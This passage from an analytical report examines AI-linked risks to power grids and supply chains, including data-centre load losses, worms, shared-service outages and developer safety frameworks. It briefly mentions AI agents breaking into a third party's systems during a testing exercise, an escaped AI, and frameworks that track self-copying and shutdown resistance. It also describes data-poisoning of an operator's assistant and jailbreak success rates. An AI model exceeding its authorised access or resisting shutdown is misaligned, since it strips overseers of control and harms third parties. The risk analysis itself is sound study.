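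In a third kind of error, a person acts on bad advice from an AI. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) imagine a transmission company whose staff consult an AI assistant. The assistant draws on manuals, incident reports, notes on the grid's layout and advice from suppliers. An adversary tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The action puts more stress on neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same wrong information and delays the repair.

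This scenario starts with an attack on an AI system, which puts it in the second Homeland Security category. An engineer who forgot to update a diagram could start the same chain of events, which would then belong in the third category. Thapa and colleagues argue that the usual classifications label parts of such an event but don't explain why it grows. They instead ask five questions: what new abilities AI gives people, how corrupted data or software gets in, how failures spread between systems, who really controls the outcome, and whether the organisation can respond. The last three questions apply equally when there is no adversary.

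AI can connect systems that look separate on a map. Two grids with no power line between them may use the same AI model or the same supplier's updates. An engineer who studies only physical connections would wrongly conclude that a fault in one could not reach the other.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means giving an AI limited permissions, isolating it from other systems, keeping a way to undo its actions, and requiring a person's approval for important ones. Human approval works well for scheduling power stations a day ahead, but a cascading failure like Spain's would be over before anyone could approve a response.

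### Losing the practice of manual control

Staff can trust an AI too much while it is working, and they can also be unable to run the grid when it stops. These problems need different remedies. A company can reduce excessive trust by showing staff when the AI is unsure or has been wrong before, but that information is little help to staff who have forgotten how to run the grid themselves.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, making people more dependent on it and leaving them fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Reliable automation makes this worse because staff get less practice at taking over. Suppose an AI needs someone to take over once every four years, and five teams share the shifts in the control room. Each team would face a real takeover about once in 20 years, so many operators would never face one, and others might make their first attempt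 during an emergency.

Grid operators can practise on simulators, as pilots do. They can also run the grid without the AI on quiet days. Both cost money, and a company that bought the AI to reduce its staff may not have enough people left to do either.

AI could well prevent more blackouts than lost skill would cause, which is the strongest argument against this concern. But the risk of catastrophe also depends on how long blackouts last. If AI halved the number of blackouts and doubled their average length, customers would spend the same total time without power, but the risk of catastrophe would rise because food and water run out only in long blackouts.

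### When data centres disconnect together

Sudden losses of data-centre load have already happened several times, unlike AI errors in a control room. The largest on PJM's grid, which serves much of the eastern United States, was on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026) and engineers at the Virginian utility Dominion gave a preliminary account two weeks later in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

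At 07:56 a wire pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. The line's relays worked as intended. They disconnected the line within about a twentieth of a second, then reconnected it several times, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves, and disconnected it again each time.

Nearby data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to their own backup power, which removed about 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. The drop in demand raised the voltage, and about a minute later the higher voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM put the total at approximately 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these two figures.

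The loss equalled 3.8% of demand on PJM's whole grid and 22% of demand in Dominion's area. The frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that sensors picked up the voltage disturbance as far away as Chicago. Operators reduced generation and brought the grid back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

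Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each disconnected about 1,500 MW of load. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia, explains why the 2024 load stayed off the grid for hours. A failed component on a power line caused six faults within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres had equipment that counted voltage dips and, after three within a minute, kept the building on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. Nobody had checked how this equipment would interact with a line that automatically reconnects several times.

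Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while a computer crash can be very expensive, so it makes sense to switch early. But companies copied designs from site to site, and thousands of devices now react in the same way at the same moment. PJM thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Both are right, since a setting that suits one building can be bad for a region with hundreds of them. Savalia works for Amazon Web Services and wants data-centre companies to help write the new settings, but the explanation does not depend on that.

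This resembles case C more than case B, because many sensible decisions add up to a danger that no single company can remove. It also shows that automated actions can reinforce one another without any AI making the decisions. Not all of the lost demand was for AI, since data centres also run websites, business software and cloud storage, and neither PJM nor Dominion separated these uses.

Larger events are possible. The two clusters of data centres in northern Virginia have recorded peak demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. If both disconnected completely at their peaks, the grid would lose about 6,400 MW of demand, or 1.7 times as much as in July.

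The rise in frequency alone would probably not cause a collapse. US standards generally require generators to stay connected below 60.5 hertz. If frequency rose in proportion to the lost demand, reaching that level would take a loss of about 20,000 MW. Voltage is the more immediate danger because it rises most around the data centres. The Iberian blackout showed that high voltage can disconnect power stations from a grid one after another. A loss of demand large enough to set off that process is a projection, but losses of demand and successive disconnections from high voltage have each occurred separately.

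### Loads that swing together

AI training can strain a grid even when the data centre stays connected. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the data centre's demand can rise and fall sharply every few seconds. If demand repeatedly fell from 500 MW to 200 MW and rose again, nearby power stations would face a 300 MW swing each time.

Power can also oscillate between large generators connected by long lines, at frequencies natural to the system. A load that rises and falls at a similar rate can make these oscillations grow, as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher. Operators can adjust generation to counter slow changes in demand, but they can't react quickly enough to swings that last a few seconds.

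E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* mentions a paper in which dozens of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that such swings could physically damage grid equipment. The warning is more credible because these companies gain nothing by exaggerating the problem. Physical damage would matter more than a brief loss of load because large transformers and generators take so long to replace. Grid companies have already recorded the swings, but the warning about damage concerns the future.

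Batteries and other storage at the data centre can absorb much of the swing, and developers can program the chips to reduce their power more gradually. The data centre's owner can use both solutions, but the grid operator may not know how much the load varies. According to E&E News, data centres usually do not have to share this information.

### What the reliability body has required

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the US grid. NERC (2026) acknowledged that the earlier losses had not shown up in planning studies, so its engineers had reason to act before the July event. In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies recommendations, and their answers showed that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres.

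A stronger alert followed on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies:

1. Collect detailed data on each data centre, including the settings that switch it to backup power.
2. Study how much of this load could connect before the grid became unstable, and what would happen if it suddenly left.
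3. Repeat the studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or takes on a different kind of work.
4. Test new data centres, if possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Prevent ordinary faults from interrupting their supply, and help their owners keep them connected through a disturbance.
6. Install recorders that capture how they behave during a fault.
7. Set up direct communication with them for emergencies.

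Companies had to reply by 3 August but did not have to carry out the actions, and according to the alert, there is no penalty for leaving them undone. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) nevertheless says that companies "must implement" them. The alert also went only to grid companies, because data centres were not subject to NERC's standards.

On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. In August NERC (2026) invited comments on drafts covering how data centres connect to the grid, what information they share, and how they coordinate their protective equipment. In October Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards had passed their final ballot. They would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above.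 An earlier draft had set the minimum at 20 MW, so the change would exempt many smaller sites that could disconnect just as abruptly.

NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM sent a separate one, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The proposed standards won't bind anyone until FERC approves them. PJM said in August that the first set would leave out the most important rule, a minimum disturbance that data centres must withstand without disconnecting. It expected that rule in 2027.

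Texas moved faster. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reported in July that the state's regulator had approved such requirements, which took effect on 1 August. Some existing data centres may need new equipment to comply, which could take years. Grid operators had a similar problem with solar and wind plants that disconnected during minor faults, and PJM began with voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. Data-centre demand is growing too quickly for another long voluntary period.

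### Cutting off electricity to stop an AI

Turchin and Denkenberger mention that people hunting for an escaped AI might cut off electricity worldwide. AIs run on computers, which need power, so people who couldn't locate a dangerous AI might see a general blackout as their last option. They would then cause the loss of industry on purpose, to avoid something they thought was worse.

GovAI estimates that a blackout in the United States destroys slightly more than half of the affected people's economic output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so at the same rate a worldwide blackout would cost about $180 billion a day. The total would reach $10 trillion, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, in about eight weeks.

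Deaths are harder to estimate. The Iberian blackout was linked to eight reported deaths in roughly 500 million person-hours without power. At that rate, a one-day worldwide blackout would kill about 3,000 people. The real number would probably be higher, because many countries have fewer backup generators than Spain, and the rate would rise steeply once hospitals ran out of fuel and cities ran out of water.

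Turning the power back on would also be difficult. Every grid would have to restart without power from its neighbours (a black start), which several Spanish regions could not manage in 2025. A planned shutdown would be easier to reverse than an accident, since crews could be at their posts with fuel and working radios. But no one could say in advance how long the shutdown should last.

Some people might still consider a worldwide shutdown, even if it would kill a million people. Counting only people alive today, it would save more lives than it took on average if it had a better than one in 8,300 chance of preventing human extinction. But with a threshold this low, a government could cause a catastrophe in response to a false alarm, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

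Governments should try narrower measures first. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers after a government order, without interrupting anyone's electricity. A government could also order particular data centres to shut down. Their operators would need to reduce demand in stages to avoid repeating the July event, when several thousand megawatts of demand left a grid without warning. A government that prepared these options would be less likely to have to choose between a general blackout and doing nothing.

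### From one region to the world

An AI error at a single grid operator would probably cause only a regional blackout, because no grid covers the whole world. A global blackout would require the same error in many places at once, for example if operators on several continents installed the same faulty update in the same week. Suppliers can prevent this cheaply by sending each update to a few customers first and waiting. That precaution fails only if the flaw stays hidden until a rare event, such as an extreme heat wave, triggers it.

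Sudden losses of data-centre load also stay within one grid, because the voltage dip that triggers them does not cross an ocean. A software failure shared by data centres in many countries could reduce their demand at the same time, but each grid would have to absorb only the drop in its own area. Even a bad outcome would be several regional blackouts, and engineers could start restoring power in all the affected regions at the same time.

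Damage from a blackout could also spread through AI. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the grid is coming to need AI, which itself needs power, water and telecommunications. If a blackout in one region outlasted the backup fuel at its data centres, grid operators elsewhere could lose the AI tools they used to forecast demand or plan repairs. They could probably keep the power on if their staff still knew how to work without those tools. Otherwise, the blackout could disrupt grids that had no electrical connection to it.

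Loss of skill is the most likely of these routes to contribute to a global catastrophe, although it cannot start a blackout by itself. It can develop in every country at the same time, for the same commercial reasons, and it makes any blackout longer. A deliberate worldwide shutdown would be global from the start, but many governments would have to accept a certain disaster to avoid one that might not happen. It is more likely that a single frightened government would black out its own country, which would be a regional loss of industry unless others followed.

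## Disruption of supply chains and shared computer systems

Goods can stop moving even where the power stays on. In case C, they stop because the few AI services that many firms share fail at the same time. No AI failure has caused this so far, but shared suppliers and software, which firms have relied on for decades, have failed before.

### How disruption passes from firm to firm

Many factories keep only a few hours' or days' stock of each part, because stock takes up space and ties up money. They often buy a part from a single supplier, since one large order is cheaper and a second supplier would need its own tools and testing. Suppose a factory with no stock has 500 such suppliers, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of missing a delivery on any given day. The factory would lack at least one part on 39% of days. Two days' stock of each part would cover most short delays.

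Shared software changes this pattern. If the suppliers all used the same program and missed deliveries only when it broke down, one day in 1,000, the factory would stop on just 0.1% of days. The factory therefore has good reason to prefer suppliers that share a system. But when the program broke down, the factory's competitors would stop too, so customers could not buy from them instead.

Disruption also spreads through unpaid bills. A company that can't process invoices stops paying its suppliers, who may run out of cash even though their own machines and computers work.

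### From a computer failure to missing cars

Suppliers faced this danger in September 2025, after hackers attacked the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The company first shut down all its computer systems worldwide (JLR, 2025). Production stopped and only began restarting, in phases, on 8 October. The three British factories make about 1,000 cars a day in total, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

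JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), from late September, describes what the company restored first. JLR increased its capacity to process invoices so that it could clear a backlog of payments to suppliers. It also restored a warehouse that supplies spare parts to dealers around the world and the financial system that handles vehicle sales to dealers. The computer failure had therefore held up existing goods as well as the production of new ones.

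JLR set up a £500 million scheme to keep its suppliers in business, which paid qualifying firms as soon as it scheduled production. The company also obtained a £1.5 billion commercial loan with a guarantee from the government's export finance agency.

The shortage of cars outlasted the computer failure. JLR (2025) reports that it sold 24.2% fewer vehicles to dealers from July to September than a year earlier. In the next three months, sales to dealers fell by 43.3%, according to JLR (2026), partly because production returned to normal only in mid-November and finished cars then had to be shipped. Sales that quarter fell by 64.4% in North America but by only 0.9% in Britain. American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models also reduced sales, so the attack does not account for the whole decline.

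Customers bought 25.1% fewer vehicles in those three months, a much smaller fall than in sales to dealers. The figures are not quite comparable, because only the customer figure includes a Chinese joint venture, but the difference suggests that dealers kept selling from stock while the factories caught up.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK about £1.9 billion. *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), from the car dealers' association NFDA, reported that the attack harmed more than 5,000 organisations although it targeted only JLR. JLR bore over half of the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

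Britain's Office for National Statistics found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's economic output. The rest of the economy kept working, and people who needed a car could buy another make, which they couldn't have done if the failure had stopped every carmaker.

### Computer worms and AI

A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers without its makers having to break into each one, so it can disable thousands of companies in a few hours. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine worms that destroy or lock up data. Their main examples are the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which they think may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

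By one estimate, WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure is based mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the losses that eight companies reported and compared those companies' trading partners with similar firms. The eight companies lost $1.8 billion, and firms further down their supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue, about four times as much.

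Those estimates could be too low or too high. They leave out governments and Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. They also count lost sales, but customers may have bought later or from a competitor. The WannaCry figure is even less reliable, because Halstead and Righetti extrapolated it from costs at English hospitals.

NotPetya infected the shipping company Maersk through a program on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. The worm nearly wiped all of Maersk's data. One crucial backup server in Ghana survived because a blackout had disconnected it shortly before the worm arrived. Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck, and a company can avoid relying on such luck by keeping a spare copy of its data permanently offline.

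Both worms could have done much more harm. A researcher found an accidental "kill switch" in WannaCry after about seven hours and largely stopped it, and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Software companies had also released fixes for the flaw that both worms used, so many potential victims had already protected themselves. Halstead and Righetti think plausible worst-case versions would have caused about $100 billion in damage.

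That figure comes from comparing several rough methods. Extending WannaCry's early growth until it reached every vulnerable computer gives a cost of $3.9 trillion. Applying Ukraine's reported loss of 0.5% of national output to the whole world gives $408 billion, and counting only the cost of replacing ruined computers gives $25 billion. Lloyd's estimated in 2019 that a worm infecting tens of millions of computers would cost between $85 billion and $193 billion.

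Halstead and Righetti reasonably reject the trillion-dollar result because defenders would disconnect and repair machines as the worm spread, and because damage stops rising in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less damage. Because security has improved since 2017, they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

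That limit may understate indirect losses. In the Lloyd's scenarios, uninfected firms lose less than half as much as infected ones, but Crosignani and colleagues found that they lost four times as much. Applying the higher ratio to the worst Lloyd's scenario would raise its cost from $193 billion to about $670 billion. That is probably too high, because companies large enough to publish their losses tend to have unusually many customers.

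### Why one skill matters so much

GovAI's study of power grids found that a very large attack would require many different skills. Halstead and Righetti see a narrower obstacle for worms, where the hardest part is finding a way into extremely common software that gives the intruder full control without anyone having to click on a link. Few groups other than the most capable states can do this.

Their best evidence is what happened after April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used these tools, appeared within about two months. North Korea, which released WannaCry, had apparently lacked only the tools for such an attack.

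Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. They asked about a scenario in which freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such tools within three months. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times as high as without the improvement in AI. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

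Some of the other answers suggest that the obstacle is broader. The median expert gave a professional hacker working alone a roughly 0% chance of completing the remaining steps within a year, and a team of ten experienced hackers only a 5% chance. But the world may have 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers. If one in 1,000 of them could complete the remaining steps, that would still be 10 to 100 people, and AI could help with those steps too.

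Most respondents expected AI to reach the level in the scenario around 2030, but progress in 2026 made that look too late. Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced 181 working attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts with the same flaws. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected defenders. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet their test if it had no safeguards and anyone could download it.

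Such a model may not be far away, since Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in general ability. They may be further behind at hacking, though.

AI also helps defenders, but Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to rise for a few weeks or months after each large advance in AI, because users take time to install software fixes. Over the longer term, developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release a program, so the danger could rise or fall.

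### Accidental failures of shared systems

Widespread failures can happen without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled millions of Windows computers. In October 2025 an error at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, disrupted more than 1,000 companies. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) describes both as near misses for a global internet outage. It cites an estimate that the CrowdStrike failure cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion.

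Another series of failures hit the United States in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services broke down on 12 November for almost 24 hours. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure grounded flights nationwide for about four hours. Problems at the bank JPMorgan Chase and Apple followed within days.

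Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the company's outage to a hidden defect exposed when three ordinary conditions coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Servers stopped responding under the load, and the system automatically redistributed traffic, much as power shifts to other lines when one fails. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

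The aviation failure had a different origin. It destabilised 17 of the 22 regional control centres of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The FAA suspected that the problem came from two sites, and a contractor was installing a new router at one of them. Chase blamed its outage on a software bug, and Apple blamed a faulty update. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had no evidence that the outages were connected or that anyone had caused them deliberately.

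Senator Mark Warner suggested an indirect connection, blaming organisations that were hurrying to repair flaws which AI now finds faster than companies can fix them. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns the outage tracker Downdetector, said the timing looked more like coincidence. Large outages had become rarer since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years.

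Downdetector records slightly more than one large US outage a week on average. If the rate is 1.1 a week and the outages are independent, a week with four or more should occur about once a year by chance, which supports Giles. The published causes don't support Warner either, because none of the companies said it had been rushing out a security fix. Microsoft had introduced its defect in July, four months before the outage.

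Warner's concern may still prove justified. In one test, Mythos produced the first working attack on a Windows flaw within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Installing patches in stages limits the harm from a faulty one but leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer. Faster attacks push companies to update every machine at once, and a single mistake can then cause a failure as widespread as CrowdStrike's.

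### Reliance on a few AI providers

Firms increasingly rely on a few cloud companies and a few AI companies. Michael Bruch, a risk adviser at Allianz Commercial, calls the concentration of digital infrastructure a new kind of "monopoly risk". The two kinds of dependence can overlap. Microsoft's November outage also affected Copilot, its AI assistant, so an office that planned to use Copilot when its email failed would have lost both. Buying AI from two suppliers gives little protection against an outage if both suppliers' systems run in the same data centre.

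AI is harder to do without than most shared software because people lose the skills to do the work it takes over. A firm without email can use the telephone, but a haulier whose AI plans every delivery needs someone who still knows which lorry can reach which customer if that AI fails.

An AI service can also make errors while it keeps running. One error in a shared service could cause thousands of food shops to order too little in the same week, much as an error in a shared forecasting model could affect many grid operators at once. The shops would not get the clear warning that an outage provides.

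AI should be easier to replace than older business software in one respect. People can give many models the same instructions in ordinary language, whereas moving a company's accounts to a new program can take years. Anthropic's customers could turn to other models during the June 2026 suspension. But a firm that uses AI to control equipment would need to test a replacement before using it.

The other providers may also lack the capacity to take on a failed provider's customers. Suppose three AI companies of equal size each use 80% of their computing capacity. If one fails and all its customers move to the other two, each would need 120% of its capacity. Unlike overloaded power lines, the companies could turn some customers away or offer them smaller models. Hospitals, power companies and food distributors would be safer if governments and providers agreed in advance which customers to serve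 first.

### From economic loss to global catastrophe

The world produces roughly $330 billion of goods and services a day. The table compares the losses with the usual $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe.

| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | Time the world takes to produce as much |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | 11 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 44 minutes |
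| Plausible worst version of the 2017 worms | $100 billion | 7 hours |
| Rough upper limit for a worm today | $150 billion | 11 hours |
| Lloyd's scenario of a major global cyberattack | $3.5 trillion over five years | 11 days |
| Threshold for a global catastrophe | $10 trillion | 30 days |

Reaching the threshold would take about 67 worms at today's upper limit. Some respondents to the GovAI survey thought that limit was too low. The median expert and the median superforecaster each estimated about a one in 1,000 chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without better AI. Halstead and Righetti consider the survey's estimates of total damage implausibly high.

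A failure of shared AI services could affect more of the economy than a worm could. If it halted a fifth of world output, the loss would reach $10 trillion after about five months. For that to happen, the providers would have to stay offline throughout, with competitors unable to replace them and firms unable to find another way of working. Each of these conditions could hold for a week, but all three are much less likely to last for months, because firms facing bankruptcy have strong reason to improvise.

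The financial loss from a disruption is a poor guide to how many people it would kill. Medicines, water treatment and fertiliser make up a small share of world output, but losing them would kill people. A $100 billion loss in car manufacturing would mostly delay purchases, while a loss of the same size in food deliveries to poor countries could be deadly. To kill millions of people, a failure would have to cut off essential goods in many countries at once, for longer than local stocks last.

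Several services would probably have to fail together. Shops need a way to order food, hauliers need fuel and drivers, and both need to pay and receive money. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) cites a US government study which warned that a hospital with electricity might still be unable to function without water and sewerage. The study also found that nobody fully understood these dependencies or how long each service could last without power. Estimates of how far a failure would spread are therefore partly guesswork.

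Manual work could keep essential goods moving even if it could not restore the whole economy. A food company that lost its forecasting system could send each shop the same delivery as the week before. Drivers could use paper lists, and governments could let trusted customers pay later. This would waste food and leave some shelves empty, but far fewer people would starve than if deliveries stopped. These methods would work only where warehouses can open their doors and move goods without the failed system.

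Software is also easier to repair at scale than transformers and generators, because engineers can copy one fix to millions of machines. They can't always do this remotely. After the CrowdStrike update, many computers could not start properly, and technicians had to fix them one at a time. Recovery would take even longer if an attack ruined the equipment itself.

Case C is therefore more likely to cause a severe recession than a global catastrophe if the power stays on and the AI services return within weeks. The danger is much greater if power companies also can no longer work without AI. A long blackout would then prevent much of the manual work too, and a lasting loss of industry could threaten the food supply.

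## How companies and governments use categories and thresholds

AI developers and lawmakers turn classifications into rules by attaching duties to the categories. A developer usually starts with a threat model, such as a small criminal group using AI to attack a power company. It then sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which an AI system would make that attack much more likely. The developer tests new models against the threshold, and a model that crosses it needs extra safeguards before release, or sometimes before further training. A disaster that fits none of the categories has no threshold, so no test result can trigger safeguards against it.

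### The main frameworks and laws

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, but gives no such figures. One of its thresholds concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as the newest.

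Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from the most capable models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the cyber threshold from the framework's previous version, which refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a number.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York's legislature first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 brought the act's definition into line with California's.

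| Framework or law | Risk categories | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Existential threats or destabilised global systems; no general figure |
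| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe" harm |
| EU code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control; others that the developer identifies | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, rights or society; no figure |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by an AI without meaningful human oversight; an AI evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident |

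The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is 200,000 times California's threshold. A low threshold is easier to justify when the duties are light. According to Anthropic, SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI's threshold is much higher, and crossing it can stop the development of a model.

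The company frameworks and the laws have influenced each other. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This helps explain why the laws concentrate on the same few dangers as the frameworks.

The laws have also widened what companies cover. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in April that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI (2026) included harmful manipulation in a separate framework for its legal obligations. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 covers cyber offence. Anyone who reads only a company's best-known framework may therefore underestimate what the company has promised to assess.

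### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI tracks an ability closely, with tests and thresholds, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** the company can test for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the level in the framework's definition.
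4. **Net new:** the same people could not have caused the harm on the same scale, or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Abilities that fail a criterion can still go on a list for further research. In 2025 this list included an AI's ability to work towards a goal for a long time without direction and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

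An attack like case A meets most of the criteria. Researchers can test an AI's hacking skills, and a blackout does harm immediately. Whether the attack is net new depends on the attacker, since AI might add little for the most capable states but could give a criminal group a new ability.

It is less certain that the harm would be severe enough. The $100 billion scenario in GovAI's study of the US grid falls short of the "hundreds of billions" threshold. If people died at the rate reported in the Iberian blackout, the scenario would kill about 270. A longer outage would probably kill more people per hour, though, and the toll could still reach thousands. OpenAI does not have to settle this, because it tracks cybersecurity as a whole and other attacks could meet the criteria more easily.

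In Case B, the problem is mainly what the threshold measures. The danger comes from a mistake that staff don't catch, and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes. A threshold that triggers safeguards when a model becomes more capable could therefore miss a weak system that a power company trusts too much.

Case C fails for a similar reason. It could meet the criterion for instantaneous harm, because people would feel the halt at once even though the firms' dependence grows slowly. But OpenAI cannot learn by testing a model how many hauliers and banks have dismissed the people who used to do the work the model now does.

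### A threshold in practice

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing obstacles to larger-scale attacks. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

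Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In the company's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses software to monitor conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

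The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer, while continuing smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The two-week pause followed an earlier incident in which other OpenAI agents broke into a third party's systems during a hacking test.

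Astra's case is good evidence that a threshold can slow a company down, but weaker evidence that the threshold is a firm limit, because OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced that the company would revise the framework.

Other companies also keep much of this judgement to themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, finds that the company relies on its own judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow those recommendations unconditionally if other companies don't. It argues that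 if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of AI development.

### Which of the three cases each framework would catch

| Framework or law | Case A: attack on a grid | Case B: error by a grid operator's AI | Case C: shared AI services fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, under cybersecurity | No | No |
| Anthropic, main policy | Not directly | Only if the AI sabotages the grid | No |
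| Google DeepMind | Yes, under cyber | Only if the AI is misaligned | No |
| EU code | Yes, under cyber offence | Possibly, as an additional risk | Possibly, as an additional risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | No | No |

California's definition might not cover the attack in case A, however many people it killed. The definition's clause on cyberattacks applies when the AI acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and in case A people choose the region and the timing.

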